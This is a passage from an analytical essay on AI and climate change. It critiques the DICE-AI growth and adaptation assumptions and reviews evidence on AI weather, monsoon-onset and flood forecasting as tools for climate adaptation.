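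Tools can cause fast growth. The three industrial revolutions on which the transformative case is based came from steam engines, electric motors and computers, none of which had general intelligence. A system like the Scientist AI, which only answers researchers' questions, could raise A just as an agent could.

The modest case also looks too low for many futures without AGI. Ye and colleagues assume that AI, not counting automation, raises productivity by 0.265% in total over the decade to 2030. That is half of an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, a well-known sceptic of AI's economic effects. Another estimate in their literature survey is 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, which over a decade adds up to roughly ten to twenty times the figure they use.

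AGI could also arrive without fast growth. Companies might not build it until the 2090s, or firms and governments might take decades to adopt it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

The transformative case also does not show the most that AGI could do. It caps the share of income going to capital at 40%, so workers still earn at least 60%, which is hard to reconcile with AI that can do nearly all cognitive work and that firms are free to use. The cap also keeps the economy well below the threshold of about 0.68 at which growth would keep accelerating. This case, which Ye and colleagues call an upper bound, is one only for AI that resembles past industrial revolutions.

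### What it costs to plan for one case

Suppose a planner gives the transformative case a weight of 20% and the modest case 80%. Both numbers are illustrative. Expected added warming in 2100 is then

0.2 × 0.8°C + 0.8 × 0.1°C = 0.24°C.

A planner who used only the modest case would allow for 0.1°C, less than half as much, and would underestimate damage by a larger factor. With low abatement and adaptation, the expected loss is 0.2 × 23.24% + 0.8 × 1.59%, or about 5.9% of consumption, nearly four times the loss in the modest case.

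The 20% is the weight on the transformative case, not a probability of AGI. To derive such a weight from a probability of AGI, the planner would need to estimate how likely fast growth is with AGI and without it. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an 80% chance of agreed AGI before 2100. If we use invented chances of 20% that AGI would produce growth like the transformative case by then, and 10% that AI short of AGI would, the weight is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 18%. On the same assumptions, someone certain that AGI will never arrive would still have a weight of 10%, and expected added warming of 0.17°C.

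A city also has to prepare for the possible outcomes rather than their average. In this example, added warming will be either 0.1°C or 0.8°C, not 0.24°C, so the city might build a sea wall for 0.1°C with foundations strong enough to raise the wall later.

### Where the adaptation figure comes from

Ye and colleagues had no measurements of how much AI reduces climate damage, and acknowledge that its potential is "not yet backed by empirical evidence". They started with estimates of damage in seventeen areas and assumed that unlimited AI capital would halve it in ten of them, including farming, health and coastal defence. They left the other seven, such as wetlands and tourism, unchanged. This lowers total damage at 3°C from 3.12% of output to 1.81%, which gives the 42% limit. They also assumed that AI would achieve half of this reduction by 2050.

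The halving is a reasonable guess, but still a guess. More than a quarter of the benefit comes from a category called "other markets", where it is hard to say what AI would do. The equation also treats every dollar of AI capital alike, so it assumes that a dollar spent on a data centre that selects advertisements protects people from floods as much as a dollar spent on one that forecasts floods. Tests of forecasting tools can help show whether the guess is about right for particular hazards, but not for the whole economy.

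To see how much this matters, Ye and colleagues varied the 42% limit between 25% and 59%. They also varied how quickly AI's carbon intensity falls and how much AI saves elsewhere. None of these changed their conclusions about carbon policy much. The choice between modest and transformative growth mattered more for warming, and the assumed damage from each degree mattered most for nearly everything. This table gives the share of AI's benefits lost to climate damage with low abatement:

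| Assumption | Modest AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21% | 27% |
| Less damage: 2.1% of output at 3°C | 5% | 25% |
| Warming slows growth: 0.6 points a year at 3°C | 106% | 45% |
| More weight on future generations | 32% | 45% |

If warming slows growth instead of taking a share of each year's output, people are slightly worse off with modest AI than with no AI, unless climate policy becomes stricter. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their damage equation isn't well suited to warming above 4°C, a level the transformative case passes before 2100. At 6.9°C, the equation without adaptation puts the loss at only 17% of output, but there is very little evidence about actual losses at that temperature.

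The investment figures describe a planner who knows from the start how profitable AI will be. The rounded results imply that this planner would have spent roughly $4 trillion on AI in 2025 in the modest case and $20 trillion in the transformative one. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion that year. Other firms and governments also spend money on AI, but probably not enough to close the gap. AI's emissions and its help with adaptation may therefore build up later than DICE-AI projects.

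### Would fast growth bring cheaper clean energy?

The transformative case assumes rapid innovation, but little of it in energy. Ye and colleagues say AI's boost to productivity can be read as automated research, but this research doesn't make solar panels or batteries any cheaper, because DICE fixes the cost of clean technology in advance. Eliminating the last tonne of emissions costs $515 in 2050, and the cost then falls by 0.1% a year, to about $490 in 2100. It is strange to assume that fifty years of research during an industrial revolution would make clean technology only 5% cheaper.

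The result is sensitive to how fast emissions per dollar of capital fall. If AI made this ratio fall by an extra 1% a year from 2040, emissions in 2100 would be 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, of the original figure. In the transformative case, that would cut them from 111 billion tonnes to 61 billion, about the same as without AI. Emissions before 2100 would still be higher than without AI, but the added warming would be well below 0.8°C.

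AI could also make fossil fuels cheaper. Will Alpine, Nathan Geldner and colleagues modelled productivity gains in both fossil fuels and renewables. Greenberg's *AI Net Climate Impact Could Be More Negative Than We Thought* reports that emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year across 64 scenarios. Productivity gains in renewables would have to be at least four times those in fossil fuels to keep emissions from rising. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI did not raise fossil fuel productivity.

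Nicholas Stern and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. According to Scientific American, this depends on directing AI at cleaner transport, energy and food. The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to, because Stern's estimates what AI could do if people used it to cut emissions, while the other includes what oil companies would do with it. Ye and colleagues calibrated AI's emissions savings to 3 billion tonnes in 2035, between Stern's range and a lower estimate from the IEA.

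Cheaper clean technology doesn't always replace fossil fuels either. John Sterman of MIT used the climate simulator En-ROADS to test what would happen if AI halved the cost of new nuclear plants. Walsh reports in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* that the climate benefit was negligible, because nuclear power displaced renewables as well as coal and gas. En-ROADS also projects that growth from AI would add to warming, which supports the direction of DICE-AI's result. But Climate Interactive, which helped develop the simulator, lists AI climate solutions and help for fossil fuel producers as outside its scope, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether AI-driven research would make clean energy outcompete fossil fuels.

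*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) calls the early emissions a "carbon debt", because AI adds to emissions now while most of the cuts it enables will come later. If AI added 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for thirty years before better technology cancelled the increase, the total would be 300 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, that would warm the planet by about 0.14°C. Most of that warming would last for centuries unless people removed the carbon dioxide from the air.

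## AI forecasts of weather and floods as a test of tools in climate adaptation

Ye and colleagues had no measurements of how much AI reduces climate damage, so they had to guess. Weather forecasting is a good place to look for such measurements, because AI systems already forecast heatwaves and monsoons, and millions of people have received the forecasts. These systems are also very far from AGI. A learned weather model takes in a description of the atmosphere and returns another one for a few hours later. It can't write a letter or decide to send a warning.

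### Learning the weather instead of calculating it

Conventional weather forecasts are based on physics. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to work out how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this step until the forecast reaches next week, which requires a supercomputer.

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), don't solve these equations. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, give the general form of such models:

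x(t + Δt) = N(x(t), b(t), θ).

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, including the wind, temperature and humidity at every point of a grid. The tested version of GraphCast has about a million points at each of 37 heights. N is a neural network with internal numbers θ, and b(t) is any outside information it needs, such as sea temperatures. The time step Δt is usually six hours. Each output becomes the network's next input, so 40 rounds give a ten-day forecast.

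Developers train the network on a reconstruction of past weather, usually ECMWF's ERA5. They might give it the state of the atmosphere at noon on a day in 1994, compare its output with the reconstruction for six o'clock that evening, and adjust θ to shrink the difference. They repeat this for many other dates. GraphCast's developers trained it this way on data from 1979 to 2017, without programming in physical rules such as that warm air rises.

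Physics still plays a large part in AI weather forecasting. ECMWF produced ERA5 by combining a physics model with observations, and most learned models need a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere before they can make a forecast. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves equations for the large-scale flow of air and uses a neural network for small-scale processes, such as those in clouds.

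Learned models need much less computing to run. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that these models can produce a new forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip. But GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that produces many possible forecasts, needs about 100 times as much computing as the other AI models that Masiwal and colleagues ran.

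Weather services usually produce a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, to show what might happen. If 10 of 50 forecasts put tomorrow above 35°C, the estimated chance is 20%. Wessel and colleagues also compared the accuracy of two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast called WeatherGen, with that of ECMWF's physics ensemble for land temperatures throughout 2022. Three days ahead, a standard error score was 25% lower for WeatherNext 2 and 17% lower for WeatherGen than for the physics ensemble. However, weather services rarely publish raw forecasts, and a simple statistical correction improved the physics ensemble's score by 14%, nearly closing the gap with WeatherGen.

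### Record-breaking heat

People most need a forecast when the weather is about to break a record. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that the AI models they tested, which had learned from past weather, forecast these events less well than physics-based models. The AI models underestimated how often records fell and how extreme they were. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* adds that the AI forecasts got worse the further the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang's explanation, in AlphaGalileo's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, is that physics-based models can represent unprecedented weather because the laws of physics still apply to it.

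Wessel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion six months later. They think that Zhang and colleagues compared two different kinds of forecast.

Suppose a city's record is 40°C, and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. Many AI models give a single forecast and learn by minimising the squared error. The best forecast by that measure is the average, 39°C, even though tomorrow's high won't be 39°C. A model that forecasts averages will therefore show no record here, however well it simulates the weather. A single run of a physics model would give 36°C or 42°C, so it might show the record. An ensemble avoids this problem because half of its forecasts would be above 40°C, and the city would know that the chance of a record was 50%.

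Comparing forecasts only on days when records were broken also favours forecasts that predict extremes too often. A forecast of a record every day would score well, because its false alarms on other days would not be counted.

When Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles on all days, both AI models predicted record heat better than the physics ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 physics forecasts issued 12 hours earlier, while the AI models gave a substantial chance of heat close to what occurred.

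Overall, records were broken 48% more often than the raw physics ensemble predicted, which matters to anyone who acts on its probabilities. Suppose a city opens cooling centres when the chance of record heat is above 10%. If the ensemble gives 8%, the centres stay shut, even though the same bias would make the true chance about 12%.

The AI models' advantage depends partly on what counts as a record. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 623,000 and 796,000 local records, but only 317,000 appear in both. The AI models performed clearly better than physics-based models on one reconstruction and had mixed results on the other. They also did better against weather station measurements, but about half of all records at the stations were still hotter than anything in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for physics-based forecasts.

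Wessel and colleagues make a convincing case that AI can forecast record heat at least as well as physics-based models. But they studied only one year and only temperature, which varies smoothly from place to place. Cities worried about floods need to know whether AI can forecast unprecedented rain, and that remains unclear. Results for storms are mixed. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which AI predicts the paths of cyclones better than physics-based models do but their strength worse. A weather service that can afford both kinds of model has good reason to keep both. KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, suggests adding simulated extremes to the training data so that AI models can learn from weather that hasn't happened yet.

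### When to plant

The largest trial of AI forecasts as a form of adaptation took place in India, where many farmers depend on the summer monsoon. Farmers who plant after the first rain may lose their seedlings if a dry spell follows, but if they wait too long, they lose part of the growing season. They therefore need to know when lasting rain will start. Researchers define this as the first five-day wet spell of normal size for the area that is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within a month.

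Masiwal and colleagues tested how well six AI models and one physics model forecast this date. In central India, most of the models were about two days more accurate than the historical average date when forecasting up to 15 days ahead. Beyond that, most did no better than the average. The researchers chose AIFS and NeuralGCM partly because both were quick to run on past seasons, and left out GraphCast because it lacked skill several weeks ahead.

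The historical average is an easy opponent, however, because farmers know more than that. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, give the example of an area where lasting rain starts in the week after 26 June in 9% of years. A farmer there who has seen no lasting rain by 26 June can rule out all the years in which it came earlier. The figures imply that this leaves about 21% of years, so the chance of rain in the coming week is

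0.09 / 0.21 ≈ 42%.

For forecasts more than a week ahead, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this simple calculation. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined the calculation with both AI models, giving each source more weight where it had been more reliable. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast scored about 15% better than the simple calculation one week ahead and remained slightly better up to four weeks ahead.

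The 2025 season was a hard test of the forecasts. The monsoon reached southern India eight days early, on 24 May, then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted this pause. Farmers who planted because of the early start could have lost their crops.

### What farmers did with the forecasts

India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes a pilot that had reached 9.45 million a year earlier, about a quarter as many. The forecasts spread much faster than AI does in businesses because the ministry already had a messaging system and the farmers didn't have to learn any software.

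Some forecasts went out too late. Aitken and colleagues divided the country into squares roughly 200 kilometres across. In seven of them, lasting rain began before any forecast went out, and in five more a forecast went out one to three days after the rain began.

The forecasts' reach and accuracy don't show whether anyone acted on them. PIB, the Indian government's press office, reports that 31% to 52% of the farmers surveyed adjusted their sowing or land preparation. The surveys can't support applying those percentages to all recipients, which would give 12 to 20 million farmers. The farmers reported their own behavior, and some would have changed their plans anyway once they saw the sky. The sample may also have been unusually attentive. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a survey in the state of Odisha that drew 70% of its sample from farmers who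 had been more likely than average to answer earlier forecast calls and listen to them.

PxD also ran a randomised comparison in Odisha. Both groups received text messages and one also received voice calls, so the comparison can measure the effect of adding calls but not the effect of the forecasts.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of an earlier monsoon forecast in about 250 villages in Telangana, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. Farmers who learned that the season would be longer than they had expected cultivated more land, added new crops and spent 34% more before the harvest, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025). Farmers who had expected too long a season adjusted the other way, so the forecast changed both groups' decisions in the right direction.

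Spending more isn't a benefit in itself, but Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge forecasts by changed decisions, not by one year's profits. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy hardy seeds with a lower yield. If the rain then comes on time, she earns less than her neighbour, though she was right to protect herself. This is a good reason not to call a forecast useless after one season, but it also means we can't learn from these studies how much damage forecasts prevent, which is the number Ye and colleagues needed.

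Many farmers have few ways to respond even to an excellent forecast. Mint's *IMD to forecast monsoon arrival at block level to help farmers* reports that only about 55% of India's sown land has irrigation. Farmers without it can postpone planting, but they can't water seedlings already in the ground. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026) reports that India's weather service launched its own AI-assisted monsoon forecasts in May 2026, covering 3,196 local districts with an error of about four days. The monsoon was late that summer, and Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, still describe weak local advice and limited irrigation as threats to farmers in rain-fed areas.

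### Countries with few weather stations

Masiwal and colleagues cite a finding that next-day forecasts in some poor countries are less accurate than week-ahead forecasts in rich ones. AI removes one cause of this gap, since a weather service no longer needs a supercomputer. It can download a free model and use decades of past weather to test how well it works locally.

That last step requires local records. India has daily rainfall data going back to 1901, and its standard dataset uses a fixed network of 1,380 stations. A country with a few dozen stations and gaps in its records has much less to check a forecast against. It also contributes fewer measurements to the estimate of current atmospheric conditions that every forecast starts from. Most of these models learned rainfall from ERA5, whose rainfall data has known errors in the tropics. In Wessel and colleagues' results for record heat,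 Africa was one of the regions where AI models improved least on physics-based models.

A shortage of data doesn't necessarily ruin a forecast. When Aitken and colleagues gave their statistical model fewer years of rainfall data, it got worse, but the combined forecast barely did. Rain gauges and the people who maintain them still need funding, and a better neural network can't measure rain that fell where there was no gauge.

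### From a river gauge to an empty street

Floods add more steps between a forecast and safety. Suppose heavy rain falls in the hills above a city. A gauge 60 kilometres upstream records the river rising, and the high water moves downstream at 6 kilometres an hour, so the city has ten hours. Evacuating the low-lying districts takes fourteen, so a warning from the gauge alone comes too late. A model that uses forecast rain to predict the flood a day earlier gives the city 34 hours, which is enough time to evacuate. A second extra day would help much less, unless the hospital needs that time to evacuate. Google's Flood Hub, a public service, uses AI to forecast river floods days ahead.

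Here is the whole sequence, with what AI could contribute at each step:

| Step | What a better tool improves | What a capable agent could take over | What needs money, construction, law or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the river | Estimates between gauges | Spotting faulty gauges and booking repairs | Gauges, upkeep, data from upstream authorities |
| Forecast the peak | Accuracy and notice | Running and comparing several models | Trained staff to take responsibility for the forecast |
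| Map the flood | Which homes flood, and how deeply | Updating the map all night | Surveys of the ground and drains |
| Order the evacuation | The estimated probability | Drafting the order, or issuing it | Legal authority |
| Warn residents | Clear wording and translation | Phoning households and answering questions | Phone coverage, sirens, trust |
| Move people | Safe routes | Dispatching buses | Buses, roads, shelters |

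A mayor has to decide how likely a flood must be before she orders people out. If an evacuation costs $2 million and would prevent $20 million of harm in a flood, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. (Putting a price on lives is crude, but any probability threshold for evacuation does so implicitly.) At a chance of 12%, ordering the evacuation is the right decision, but it will be a false alarm about seven times in eight. Residents who have spent several nights in a school gym for nothing may ignore the next order. Sharper forecasts would reduce false alarms by replacing many forecasts of 12% with some of 2% and a few of 60%, but having an AI agent issue the order faster would not.

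Losses at each step multiply. Suppose that the forecast catches 80% of floods in time, the mayor orders an evacuation in 90% of those cases, the warning reaches 85% of residents, 75% of those believe it, and 70% of those are able to leave. On average,

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 32%

of the people in danger get out. A perfect forecast would raise this to 40%. An agent that forecast perfectly and also ordered every evacuation at once would get 45% of them out, if the law let it. The city could do slightly better, 46%, by keeping its old forecast and making sure that everyone who wanted to leave had transport and somewhere to go.

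These numbers are invented, and in another city the forecast might be the weakest part. If it predicted only 20% of floods, 8% of people would get out, and a perfect forecast would multiply that by five. Better tools should therefore help most where forecasts are now worst, as long as warnings can reach people.

Evacuation also doesn't protect houses. Residents can take their documents and perhaps the car, but the water still ruins the ground floor. Preventing that damage takes walls, drains, pumps or a decision to stop building there. So even excellent warnings can't confirm Ye and colleagues' assumption that unlimited AI capital would halve damage to coasts.

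### How much of this needs AGI?

Forecasting is one of many uses of AI as a tool for climate adaptation. Sirmacek, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *The potential of artificial intelligence for achieving healthy and sustainable societies*, list AI systems that detect forest fires early, map trees and predict which parts of a city will overheat. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, draw on more than 8,500 publications and find great potential for AI in research on areas including freshwater, oceans, cities and interconnected shocks. They discuss AI as a research method, so their review is better evidence of what scientists might learn than of losses avoided. They also warn that AI's need for cooling water can fall on places already short of it, which would make adaptation harder. Google DeepMind paid for the review's workshop and research assistance,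 and two of its authors work there.

Very little of this requires AGI, or even an agent. The weather models are narrow and reactive. People chose to forecast the monsoon, selected the models and sent the messages.

Agents could take over some of that work without being AGIs. Testing several weather models on sixty years of Indian rainfall is a well-specified task with known correct answers, the kind of work the agents of 2026 did best. A weather service with three forecasters might gain a lot from such an agent. But part of the design came from asking farmers, who said they didn't count rain in April or May as the monsoon. Aitken and colleagues changed their definition of the monsoon to match, because forecasting rain that farmers ignore wouldn't help them plant.

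Other hopes depend more on AGI. People expect very advanced AI to invent crops that survive extreme heat, much cheaper ways to remove salt from seawater, or robots that build a sea wall for a tenth of today's price. A system that only advises scientists might help with some of these inventions, as Bengio and colleagues hope, but it couldn't build sea walls. Even with AGI, a new crop would need several seasons of testing.

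Cheap construction would change adaptation more than another improvement in forecasting, because it would help with the steps that forecasts don't address. A scenario in which AI remains a tool can reasonably include much better warnings, even in poor countries, if it also includes the money to deliver and act on them. There is much less reason to assume in such a scenario that protecting a whole coastline becomes cheap.
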